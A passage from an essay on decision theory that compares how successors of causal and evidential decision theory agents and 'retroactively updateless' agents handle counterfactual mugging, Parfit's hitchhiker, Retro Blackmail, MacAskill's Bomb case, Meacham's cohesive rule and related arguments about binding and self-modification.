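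The EDT agent does not need a near-perfect Omega to prefer paying. Let r be the amount by which installing the paying entry, rather than the refusing one, raises the agent's probability that Omega predicted payment. Paying is then better by r × $5,000 − $50, which is positive whenever r is above 1%. Some EDT agents, however, would put r at zero. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refinements of EDT, due to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, that can be used to make the theory recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Roughly, an agent that already knows which way it is inclined already has the evidence that its act would have given it. An agent that reasoned this way about its own rewrite would learn nothing new about Omega's prediction from the entry it chose, so its successor would refuse, as son of CDT does. The contrast between the two successors therefore holds for standard EDT, which recommends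 one-boxing.

The evidence that counts is also the parent's, not the successor's. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues for a similar rule in cases where agents resemble one another but don't predict one another. An EDT agent wants its successor to act on the correlations the parent had when it made the change, regardless of any new ones the successor acquires. In Omega's game, the successor knows that the coin landed tails by the time Omega asks for money, so paying can no longer be evidence of a coming reward. It pays because installing that entry was good news at 7:00.

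#### The creator and its program

A 2009 online exchange concerned the same difference in dates. One participant had proposed that an artificial agent S should respond to each input with the output its creator R would have entered for it in a complete lookup table. The participant noted that such a program pays in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, because R would have wanted it to.

Another participant then asked what S would do if Omega had started the game before R began coding. R doesn't know about the game, but S does, and S can tell from its inputs that the coin came up tails. The proposer at first saw no difficulty. R would have thought a mugging very unlikely to be under way, but would have considered heads and tails equally likely if one was. R's expected utility is therefore highest if S pays.

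The questioner replied that this depends on how R makes decisions. If R follows CDT, it will reason that on heads Omega has already predicted what S would do on tails, so programming S to pay wouldn't cause Omega to hand over $10,000. On tails, paying would lose $100. R might well agree that creators of paying programs do better on average, but it finds that "give $0" is the better instruction under every prediction Omega could have made. The proposer then realised that the prediction, and not just the toss, was supposed to have come before the coding, and agreed that S would not pay.

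The first answer was right if only the coin had landed, and the second if Omega had also made its prediction. In both cases, S knows the result and R does not, but S's knowledge does not affect the verdict. The questioner was still dissatisfied and suspected that there was a stricter kind of consistency. Under it, if an earlier agent Q had created R, R would have to build S to act on Q's beliefs. The questioner could not turn this into a claim that one could prove or refute.

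#### Retro Blackmail

So far the exception has only lost son of CDT a reward, but it can also expose the agent to threats, as in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to have it switched off, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this, and can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

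The researcher has yet to decide, but will base the decision on a copy of the old code, which a rewrite now can't alter. Let v be the CDT agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. If that happens, the agent loses $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so writing "refuse" has an expected cost v × $50 million higher than writing "pay". The CDT agent therefore writes "pay", and the researcher, who can work this out from the old code, releases the virus.

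Standard EDT reasoning leads to the opposite entry, "refuse". Installing it is evidence that the researcher foresaw a refusal and will leave the virus alone, while installing "pay" is evidence of a $100 million loss. A retroactively updateless agent also refuses, because it would have committed to refusing before the researcher had the code. So only son of EDT and the retroactively updateless agent keep their money in this case.

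### When the agent already knows the result

Return to Omega's game, and suppose that at 6:50, ten minutes before the rewrite, the agent learned that the coin had landed tails. Its probability of heads at 7:00 is zero. The paying entry now has the same value for both parents:

0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100

Both write "refuse", for the same reason that CDT and EDT agents refuse in Nesov's original case. The timing of Omega's prediction makes no difference, since a favorable prediction could earn money only if the coin landed heads.

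Only the retroactively updateless agent pays. It goes back to its probabilities at 6:00, finds that a commitment to pay would have been worth $4,950, and hands over the $100 as if it had made one. An agent that has never rewritten itself faces the same situation in *Counterfactual Mugging*. As Stastny also concludes, becoming the son of any theory after Omega has asked for the money gives an agent no reason to pay.

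Philosophers have a related idea, resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan one made earlier even when the reasons for it have lapsed. The essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that a resolute agent doesn't need a separate stage at which it binds itself. The retroactively updateless agent doesn't need one either, but it can also follow a plan it never made. At 6:00 it may have had no plan about Omega, and may never have heard of Omega, yet it still follows the plan it would have made.

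Knowledge of the result can also be partial. Suppose a bystander told the agent at 6:50 that the coin landed tails, and Omega has yet to make its prediction. If the agent's probability of tails is now t, the paying entry is worth

(1 − t) × $10,000 − t × $100

This is positive when t is below about 99%. An agent that is 95% sure it has lost still values the entry at $500 − $95 = $405, so both successors pay. If Omega looked at 6:45 instead, son of EDT still pays and son of CDT refuses. Evidence about the coin therefore changes the entry's value gradually, and with these stakes it must be very strong to change what the agent writes.

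### The hitchhiker at three moments

Parfit's hitchhiker has no coin toss, so the only events that might come before the agent's change are the driver's reading of its face and the news of her decision. As before, the driver is 99% accurate and the ride costs $1,000.

If the agent rewrites itself before the driver looks at its face, both parents install the paying entry. That entry will show in the agent's face, so it is worth $979,010, the same as a binding promise.

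Suppose instead that the agent can rewrite itself after the driver has looked at it but before it hears her decision. She has judged what the agent will eventually do, rewriting included, with her usual accuracy. The CDT agent treats her judgment as fixed. If p is its probability that she will take it to town, the paying entry costs p × $1,000 and gains nothing. A CDT agent that knows itself well will expect that she saw a refuser, so p is about 1% and the entry costs about $10. It would therefore reject the entry. The EDT agent treats the paying entry as evidence that she saw someone who would pay, which makes the entry better by the full $979,010. It therefore adopts the entry, and its successor pays in town.

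Finally, suppose the agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes in town, at the cash machine. Both parents already know that the driver rescued them, so they rewrite themselves to refuse to pay. The retroactively updateless agent pays, because it would have committed to paying before the driver looked at it.

In town the agent has learned the prediction, whereas in Omega's game it learned about the coin. Either kind of knowledge can stop son of EDT from paying. If an EDT agent had looked in Omega's notebook at 6:50 and read that Omega had predicted payment, its choice of entry at 7:00 would have given it no further evidence about the prediction. The paying entry would then have cost it $50, as it does the CDT agent, even though it didn't know how the coin landed.

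### Where the agents part

The verdicts in the seven cases are as follows.

| Case | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | Retroactively updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega: toss and prediction both after the change | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Omega: toss before the change, result unknown; prediction after | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Omega: toss and prediction both before the change, both unknown | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
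| Omega: agent knew of tails before the change | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Hitchhiker: change before the driver reads the agent's face | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Hitchhiker: change after she reads it, decision unknown | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Hitchhiker: change in town, after the rescue | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The pattern follows from the sums the three agents maximise. P₆ denotes the agent's probabilities at 6:00 and P₇ its probabilities at 7:00, updated on whatever it learned in between.

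- Retroactively updateless agent: Σ P₆(E | commit to f at 6:00) × U(E)
- Son of EDT: Σ P₇(E | install f) × U(E)
- Son of CDT: Σ P₇(E | do(install f)) × U(E)

In these cases, son of EDT differs from the retroactively updateless agent only when something the parent learned before the change alters which policy is best. Most of what an agent learns, such as news about the weather or a weak rumor about the coin, doesn't change whether paying Omega is the best policy. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* takes much the same view, predicting that any cases where son of EDT acts less reasonably than an updateless agent will occur only around the moment of its creation.

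Son of CDT differs from the retroactively updateless agent for the same reason. It also differs whenever a policy's advantage comes from how someone responds to the agent and that response is based on information the rewrite could not have affected, even if the parent has learned nothing. This second difference explains the two rows in which son of CDT refuses and son of EDT pays.

The retroactively updateless agent is the only one that pays in every case in the table, but it can refuse in other cases. No-mega gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose that at 6:00 the agent thought it equally likely to meet either of them, that at 6:50 it learned for certain that it would meet Omega, and that Omega's prediction and toss are both still to come at 7:00. The two successors pay, since a policy of paying is now worth $4,950. Under the 6:00 probabilities, a policy of paying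 was worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and a policy of refusing was worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The retroactively updateless agent therefore refuses Omega because of a No-mega that it knows it will never meet.

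## The argument for acting as if committed from the earliest moment

The retroactively updateless agent judged its policies by what it had believed at 6:00, but it could just as well have gone back to 5:00, or to the year before. Anyone who thinks such an agent acts well needs a reason for going back at all, and the most natural reason seems to support going back as far as possible. Suppose an agent learned that the coin had landed tails before it could rewrite itself, so that both son of CDT and son of EDT would refuse to pay Omega. The argument that it should pay anyway has four premises.

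1. By the agent's earlier beliefs, the best policy was to pay Omega on tails.
2. What it is rational for an agent to do does not depend on whether it happened to have a means of binding itself.
3. Any reason the agent has to defer to its self of 7:00 is equally a reason to defer to its self of 6:59, and so on back.
4. This regress stops at the first moment when the agent had beliefs and aims.

The agent should therefore follow the policy that was best at that first moment, even if it had never heard of Omega then and could not have committed to anything.

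The claim about earlier beliefs is mostly arithmetic, since before the toss, paying was worth $4,950 more in expectation than refusing. Most of the dispute is about whether those beliefs still bind the agent after the toss.

### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

When CDT or EDT agents do badly, defenders of these theories can blame the agent's lack of a useful ability instead of the theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave this defence in 2004 for a case called Satan's Apple. Meacham (2010) retells the case with numbers in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that the offers end after two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to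 her.

Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking the one in front of her leaves her slightly better off, because one more piece cannot change the number she takes from finite to infinite. So she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or almost 1 by stopping after a hundred.

An Eve who could bind herself would commit to taking some large finite number of pieces and stay in the Garden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is unfortunate but not irrational. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general idea that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Binding here means having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan. Willpower would not help, since a strong-willed Eve who follows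 the standard theory still decides to take each piece.

The principle would also excuse agents that do badly because of something they learn. In a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius, someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while a bettor who always backed the Yankees could expect to gain $7. An EDT agent able to bind itself before hearing the predictor would back the Yankees every time.

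Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, comparing it to an excuse some defenders of CDT have offered in another case. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would choose. CDT gives him no stable answer, since any reason to expect himself in one city is a reason to prefer the other. The defenders reply that if he had a coin whose result Death could not foresee, he would have an even chance of surviving and the instability would disappear. But he has no such coin, and learning that he would be better off with one doesn't help him choose a city. Meacham argues that a problem with a binding option is likewise a different problem from the one Eve faces.

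He does accept a narrower excuse, that it would be unfair to blame any particular decision rule for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. His case against CDT and EDT therefore needs an example of a rule that avoids these results without binding.

### Meacham's cohesive rule

Meacham's example is a rule under which an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. It starts from comprehensive strategies, which assign an available act to every decision problem the agent might face. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

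CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are the possible worlds, ic gives the agent's initial credences, and iu gives its initial utilities. In the evidential version, ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial probability of a world given that the agent follows CS. The causal version instead uses a probability that reflects only what following CS would cause. The agent finds a strategy with the highest score and performs the act that strategy assigns to its present problem.

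Under this rule, an agent that initially gave heads and tails equal probability pays Omega without a contract, Eve may stop after a million pieces, and the evidential bettor backs the Yankees.

An agent may not remember what it first believed, and its aims may have changed. Meacham therefore gives a second formula, which uses only the agent's present state:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

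The agent considers each set of initial credences icᵢ it might have had, weights each set by its present credence cr that it had those initial credences, and uses its present utilities u.

Edward McClennen's resolute choice and David Gauthier's theory are closely related views. A resolute Eve who planned to stop after a million pieces must stop there, but only because she made the plan. Gauthier judges dispositions to choose. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes him as saying that a disposition is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Meacham's rule suits the argument better because it requires no special willpower and, like retroactive updatelessness, no earlier plan.

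Meacham acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. The strategy "go and don't drink" scores higher than staying at home, so under the cohesive rule she should go to the bar, where she will probably drink. Strategies are scored as if the agent will carry them out, and an agent that doubts it will follow through can do badly by acting on that assumption.

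### Whether binding makes a difference

Meacham's criticism removes an excuse, but it does not show that binding is irrelevant to what an agent should do. He objected that a problem with a binding option differs from one without it. If so, that an agent would rationally commit to paying in the first problem does not settle whether it should pay in the second. A defender of CDT can give up the Binding Principle and conclude, on the merits, that refusing Omega is correct.

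The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more direct case. Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb in the desert that would blow off his arm if he refused to pay in town. With the bomb in place, paying is obviously sensible. Carlsmith asks why the man shouldn't just pay without the expense of the bomb. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni answers by imagining that the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do so, because her son is already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the man in town is in roughly the same position as his mother, since he shares his earlier self's values but cannot affect the rescue.

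The comparison leaves out that the driver predicted the man's payment to her but made no prediction about his mother. Someone who thinks a choice can matter through a prediction already made will see a difference between the two payments. DiGiovanni argues that once the man is certain of the rescue, neither payment can make it more likely.

Greene explains disagreements like this one by comparing decision theory to an experiment. If the experimenter holds the prediction in Newcomb's problem fixed and varies the act, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies people's decision theory and lets the predictor respond to each person, one-boxers earn far more. Greene favors the second kind of experiment, which would support following a good policy even without a binding contract.

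In Omega's game, however, the experimenter must also decide whose winnings to count. Among all players, those who would pay when asked end up with $4,950 more on average than those who would refuse. Among only the players Omega asks for money, those who pay end up $100 poorer than those who refuse. Varying theories instead of acts does not settle which group is the right comparison for an agent that knows Omega has asked it for money.

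### Rationality at a single time

DiGiovanni's comparison with the mother draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's theory that rationality applies separately to each "time-slice", meaning the agent at one moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that what an agent ought to believe at a given time does not depend directly on what it believes at other times. He also argues that the agent should treat its beliefs about its own past and future attitudes as it treats its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

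Hedden considers a case that seems to count against this. A physicist who changes his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics between breakfast, lunch and tea without new evidence seems irrational in a way that a conference of disagreeing physicists does not. Hedden replies that the conference members may disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they too would have to agree.

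One of Hedden's reasons comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. He thinks we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her present evidence, without first settling whether she is the original.

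*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) applies a similar view to action. An agent's options are the decisions it can make now, so a sequence of acts over time is not an option. Hedden uses Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a left-wing radical at 20 but knows he will be equally right-wing at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract to give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he does both, he will have spent $100,000 on donations that cancel out, and at both ages he considers this worse than giving nothing. If he cannot control at 20 what he will do at 60, each decision may still be rational when he makes it. Hedden compares the nobleman at the two ages to two people in a prisoner's dilemma.

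On this view, the agent that knows the coin landed tails owes nothing to its earlier self. DiGiovanni allows that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can. But if the earlier self only forms an intention, the later self has no more duty to carry it out than a stranger has.

Time-slice rationality is a serious objection to deferring to an earlier self, but it does not rule out every updateless rule. Meacham's second formula depends only on the agent's present credences, present utilities and available acts. It therefore gives the same answer to any two agents in the same present state, whatever their histories, which satisfies Hedden's first requirement. However, the formula gives special weight to what the agent thinks its own first credences were, which conflicts with treating its past self like anyone else. That conflict disappears if all agents ought to start from the same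 credences.

DiGiovanni further objects that, even then, the claim that paying maximises money relies on probabilities that treat the coin toss as undecided, though the agent knows how the coin landed. Judging success by those probabilities, DiGiovanni argues, already assumes that the agent should be updateless.

### Obeying beliefs one no longer holds

Meacham reports that several people have raised much the same complaint, asking why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He answers that it depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes the standard theory. If it means following the cohesive rule, an agent that follows the rule is doing what is reasonable given its current credences. If the question is why anyone should believe the cohesive rule, he answers that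 it gives the intuitively right verdict in enough cases.

MacAskill (2019) raises a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should surely choose hummus. Abram Demski replied that an updateless agent does choose hummus, because its best policy was to choose whichever sandwich it turned out to prefer, just as it carries an umbrella only when the sky is dark.

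Demski has also distinguished two kinds of problem in which updateless reasoning helps. In the first, the agent doing the reasoning gets the benefit. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has limited computing power and the agent is powerful enough to work out what the predictor concluded. If the agent uses that knowledge, it will take both boxes, and the predictor, foreseeing this, leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses without using the knowledge gets the million. In a counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the benefit goes to a possible self who saw heads, and the agent that pays no longer believes that self exists. Demski calls the claim that updateless reasoning has higher expected value in such cases quite subjective, since it depends entirely on the prior.

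A decision theory can succeed in problems like the limited predictor's without also paying in muggings. Demski thinks the reverse is unlikely, and finds it plausible that the two kinds of problem call for different mechanisms. An agent could therefore accept that binding makes no difference when it would itself be better off if it had been bound, and still refuse Omega. The four premises require the stronger claim that binding makes no difference even when only a possible self would have gained.

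### A box with a bomb in it

Meacham rests his case on verdicts about examples, so an example in which the verdict looks terrible should count against his case. MacAskill offers one called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect and will meet no more predictors.

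Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Before the prediction, the two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb have these expected costs:

- Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D, because the bomb is there only if the predictor errs
- Take Right: almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the better policy if D is below $10²⁶. An updateless agent with these starting credences therefore takes Left and burns to death. So does an agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which is closely related to the timeless theory. Agents that follow CDT or EDT pay the $100.

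MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain which state the world is in and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most utility. Paying Omega also breaks this principle, since the agent knows it will lose $100 and get nothing in return. Anyone who would pay Omega but not take Left therefore needs a relevant difference between the cases, and the size of the loss is not one if the probabilities already allow for it.

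One defender of functional decision theory compared the agent at the boxes to a gambler who lost a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds and then complained that it had been a bad bet. Demski replied that a decision problem should always specify a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that agents should be judged by how they do across everything that procedure produces. Of every trillion trillion agents disposed to take Left, about one burns and the others each save $100.

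Another commenter noticed that MacAskill's story doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it saw none, an agent that sees one knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The updateless agent can then take Right without affecting the prediction, because its policy for an empty box is still to take Left. The problem remains if the predictor simulated what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

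Demski's procedure explains why an agent would choose, before the prediction, to be disposed to take Left. It is a weaker argument for taking Left once the agent sees the bomb, just as the expected gain of $4,950 is a weaker argument for paying Omega once the agent knows the coin landed tails. Many people find it much clearer that one should pay $100 to avoid burning to death than that one should pay Omega. For them, Bomb is a reason to doubt that binding is irrelevant, and Meacham's appeal to intuition doesn't justify dismissing that reason.

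### Going back a minute at a time

If one accepts that binding makes no difference, whether the agent should go back from 7:00 to 6:59 depends on why it deferred to 7:00. Son of CDT acts on the 7:00 table because the agent installed that table at 7:00. The agent installed nothing at 6:59, so this reason doesn't apply there. If the agent instead defers to 7:00 because the policy was best by its beliefs then, regardless of whether it could install it, the same reason applies at 6:59. The regress therefore only extends the claim about binding to earlier times.

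Knowledge can't be the reason for deferring to an earlier self either, because the further back the agent goes, the less that self knew. People usually defer to those who know more, and Hedden would have agents defer to whomever they take to be experts.

A reader of Schmied's 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggested that an agent need only imagine committing at some time before the first experience that revealed the problem. Often all such times give the same verdict, because nothing the agent learned between them bears on the choice. But the choice of time can matter when the agent did learn something relevant. Suppose that at 5:00 the agent thought there was a 10% chance of meeting No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega, and otherwise expected to meet Omega. A rumor then raised that chance to 50% by 6:00, and by 7:00 the agent knew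 it would meet Omega.

| Time of the beliefs | Chance of No-mega | Value of a policy of paying | Value of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | 10% | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 6:00 | 50% | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| 7:00 | 0% | $4,950 | $0 |

The agent should pay if it goes by its beliefs at 5:00 or 7:00, but refuse if it goes by its beliefs at 6:00, so it cannot defer to all three. A supporter of the argument can say that at 6:00 the agent should already have been deferring to its 5:00 beliefs, so the earliest beliefs take priority. But the agent also had beliefs before 5:00, so what it should do depends on where the regress stops.

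Stopping at the agent's first beliefs avoids an endless regress, but Meacham himself is uncomfortable with this choice because using the first credences instead of the last seems arbitrary. Hedden's duplicates raise another difficulty. The first beliefs of the woman in Los Angeles date from a childhood in New York if she is the original woman, but from her arrival if she is a new person. Two experts who agreed about everything she knows and wants could therefore disagree about whether she should pay Omega, just because they held different theories of personal identity.

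### What stability can establish

Going back to the beginning appeals partly because of the thought that an agent should never want to replace itself. Unlike plain CDT and EDT agents, an updateless agent doesn't want to. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn this thought into theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They treat an agent's wish to switch to another decision theory as a kind of inconsistency, and look for conditions under which an agent has no reason to modify itself.

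Their simplest result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The result assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behavior it produces. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, some other policy produces the same outward behavior without the rewriting, perhaps by only pretending to rewrite. Because the world is fair, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers a policy of self-modification.

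If an agent chooses its acts one at a time, Demski and colleagues also have to assume that it faces no coordination problem between its own choices, because it could otherwise gain by rewriting itself to choose them together. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of pressing, tells it that this is the second attempt, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, it expects $4.50 from red and only $1 from green, so it presses red and misses the $10 it would get by choosing both acts together. Demski and colleagues also prove a version of the result for agents that cannot foresee exactly what they will do, but it requires an agent to estimate accurately how good its future choices will be.

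In all these proofs the agent judges itself by its own prior, and the proofs hold wherever that prior came from. An updateless agent passes the test whether it uses its credences from 5:00 or from 6:00. The successor with a 7:00 cutoff is also stable, because it too applies a single fixed standard to every later choice. In the No-mega example, the agent with the 6:00 credences refuses Omega and the successor pays, and neither expects to gain by becoming the other.

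Consistency is a reason for an agent not to keep changing the standard by which it judges policies, but it gives no reason to prefer an early standard to a late one. An agent that always uses its 7:00 standard is already consistent, so anyone who wants it to go back further has to rely on the claim that binding is irrelevant.

### Keeping the commitment without calling the act rational

An agent can also value commitments and still think that what is rational depends on whether it has actually bound itself. MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own consequences. On this view, paying the driver in town is an irrational act that results from a rational disposition, as it is on the theory of self-interest that Parfit examined.

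Schmied develops a similar idea under the name "commitment theory". Like Stastny's commitment about commitments, it begins with a single general resolution, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This resolution, which Schmied calls the "great commitment", leads to the same acts as functional decision theory. Schmied needs to claim only that people can form a strong enough attachment to acting as their past selves would have wanted, not that these acts are rational.

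Schmied tests the proposal on a version of Bomb in which Right holds a messy glitter bomb and Omega has predicted what the agent would do if it saw the live bomb in Left. The committed agent weeps, reaches for Right, finds that it cannot betray its past self, and takes Left. Its choice seems easier to understand as loyalty than as good reasoning. Schmied objects to Meacham's rule on this same point, because the rule makes burning to death the rational choice.

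Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but this is true of only part of what it might cover. In Schmied's telling of Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller is thankful to have made the commitment before entering the desert. But if an agent first commits after learning that Omega's coin landed tails, a version that reaches back to 6:00 costs it $100 and gains it nothing, just as the paying entry did. Schmied thinks the gap hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough before they commit.

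Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought settling what rationality means was more important than making particular recommendations easier to accept. Until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which an agent should always do what is rational, he did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments, and defended the proposal mainly as a way to start a conversation. Dai worried that a compromise made to persuade people would leave them with a muddled concept that was hard to correct later.

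## Which starting point counts, and why history matters

An agent that defers to an earlier standard has to defer to a particular one, and which one can depend on events that seem irrelevant to how it ought to choose.

### Alike at noon

Suppose there are two copies of a CDT program, Early and Late. Early rewrites itself at 7:00, and Late does so at 7:05 because its download took five minutes longer. Omega scans both at 7:02 and presents each with Newcomb's problem at noon. By then, both have the same information about the boxes, the scan and each other, and both want as much money as possible.

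Early filled in its table before the scan, so its entry for a 7:02 scan is to take one box. Late filled in its table after the scan, when no entry could change what Omega had seen, so its entry is to take both. If Omega predicts both entries correctly, Early gets $1,000,000 and Late gets $1,000. If Omega is right 99% of the time, Early gets an average of $990,000 and Late gets $11,000, so the slow download cost Late $979,000 on average.

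Each successor remembers a different time of rewriting, but the two would choose differently even without that memory. Suppose a technician erases both agents' memories of the whole morning. Each table has an entry for an agent with that gap in its memory, and the program that filled in the entry had access to the time. Early therefore still takes one box and Late still takes both, even though they now have the same beliefs.

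Successors of EDT agents would both take one box here, because an EDT agent treats the entry as evidence about the scan, whichever comes first. Their behavior depends on a different accident, which is whether they learned something before or after rewriting themselves. Suppose Omega's coin landed tails at 6:30 and two EDT agents both rewrite themselves at 7:00. One hears the result at 6:59 and the other at 7:01. At noon, the agent that heard at 6:59 refuses to pay Omega and the other pays, though they now know the same things.

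An agent that goes back to its first beliefs escapes both accidents, provided that it already had beliefs before the scan and the news. Its verdict depends instead on what those beliefs were. Let h be its first credence, meaning the probability it first gave, that Omega's coin lands heads. A policy of paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore better when

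h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100

h × $10,100 > $100

h > 1/101

which is just under 1%.

A sensible agent could easily start below that figure. Suppose the coin landed before either of two agents existed, and a witness who is wrong once in 200 times reports tails. An engineer switches on one agent and then gives it the report, but loads the report into the other agent before switching it on. Omega examines both agents later. The agent that began without the report started with a credence of 1/2 in heads, so paying has an expected value of $4,950 by its starting credence. The agent that began with the report started with a credence of 1/200, so paying has an expected value of $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50. When Omega announces tails, both agents have the same evidence, but the first pays and the second refuses.

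A mistaken first opinion about coins in general does less harm than one might expect. Suppose an agent starts out almost certain that Omega's coin favors tails, then inspects the coin and finds it fair. Its policy can include the condition "if the inspection shows a fair coin". The inspection would have had the same result whichever side later came up, so the decision depends on the agent's initial credence in heads given a fair coin. If that was one half, the agent pays. The engineer's timing matters because the witness would probably have reported something else if the coin had landed heads.

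The threshold also depends on the stakes. If Omega asks for c dollars and offers R, the agent pays when h exceeds c/(R + c). If two agents have different first credences, however small the difference, some choice of c and R puts the threshold between them, so that one pays and the other refuses.

### Doing what one's creator would have chosen

In 2009 Wei Dai looked for an "exceptionless" decision theory, one that would need no special clauses for awkward cases. In the exchange about a creator and its program, he proposed that the program return whatever output its creator would have entered in a complete table, given enough time and computing power.

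The program can still treat some dates differently, even though its code has no clause about dates. If its creator followed CDT and wrote it at 7:00, the creator would have entered "take both boxes" for a scan at 6:59, and the program takes both. Dai conjectured that the behavior of a program without a date clause depends on the theory its creator followed when writing it. If the creator followed Yudkowsky's timeless theory, the program would be equivalent to a timeless agent. If the creator followed CDT, the program would have no reason to rewrite itself and would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. (In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.) Dai assumed that the players could not check each other's code, so a CDT creator would see no way for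 a cooperative entry to cause cooperation in return.

As with son of CDT, the part about Newcomb's problem holds only for predictors that read the code after its creation. The conjecture also means that two programs with the same rule, aims and information can act differently because their creators accepted different theories.

One participant objected that human creators don't run on a decision theory, and that how a creator thinks has no bearing on what makes a good design. Dai answered that the creator could itself be an AI. If the creator was human, the program could use a selection of decision theories, priors and utility functions that roughly matched the person. He added that he was exploring the idea, not claiming it was good design. If anything, his answer makes the dependence on accident easier to see, because whether the program takes a second box would depend on how its programmer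 happened to feel about Newcomb's problem.

The creator usually had a creator too, and Dai's questioner suspected that S should act on the beliefs of Q, which created R. On this view, which past selves S labels "creators" should make no difference, because they are all stages of one process.

Suppose Q wrote R at 6:00, when neither knew anything about Omega's coin. At 6:50 R learned the coin had landed tails, and at 7:00 it wrote S. If S does what R would have chosen, it refuses to pay, because by then R valued paying at −$100. If S does what Q would have chosen, it pays, because Q valued a policy of paying at $4,950.

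The two answers differ only because Q left R free to update. If Q had installed a complete table in R, the table would have specified what to write at 7:00 after learning about the coin, and R would have written an S that pays. So going back to Q means following a commitment that Q could have imposed on R but didn't, which is retroactive updatelessness with two programs instead of one.

It is also hard to say where the chain of creators should end. A program comes from a programmer, who comes from parents, more distant ancestors and finally evolution, which has no beliefs to defer to. If the rule went back to the earliest creator with beliefs, a program's dealings with Omega would depend on the beliefs of some long-extinct animal. They would also depend on the animal's aims, because Dai's rule uses the creator's utility function as well as its beliefs.

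### Odd preferences about dates

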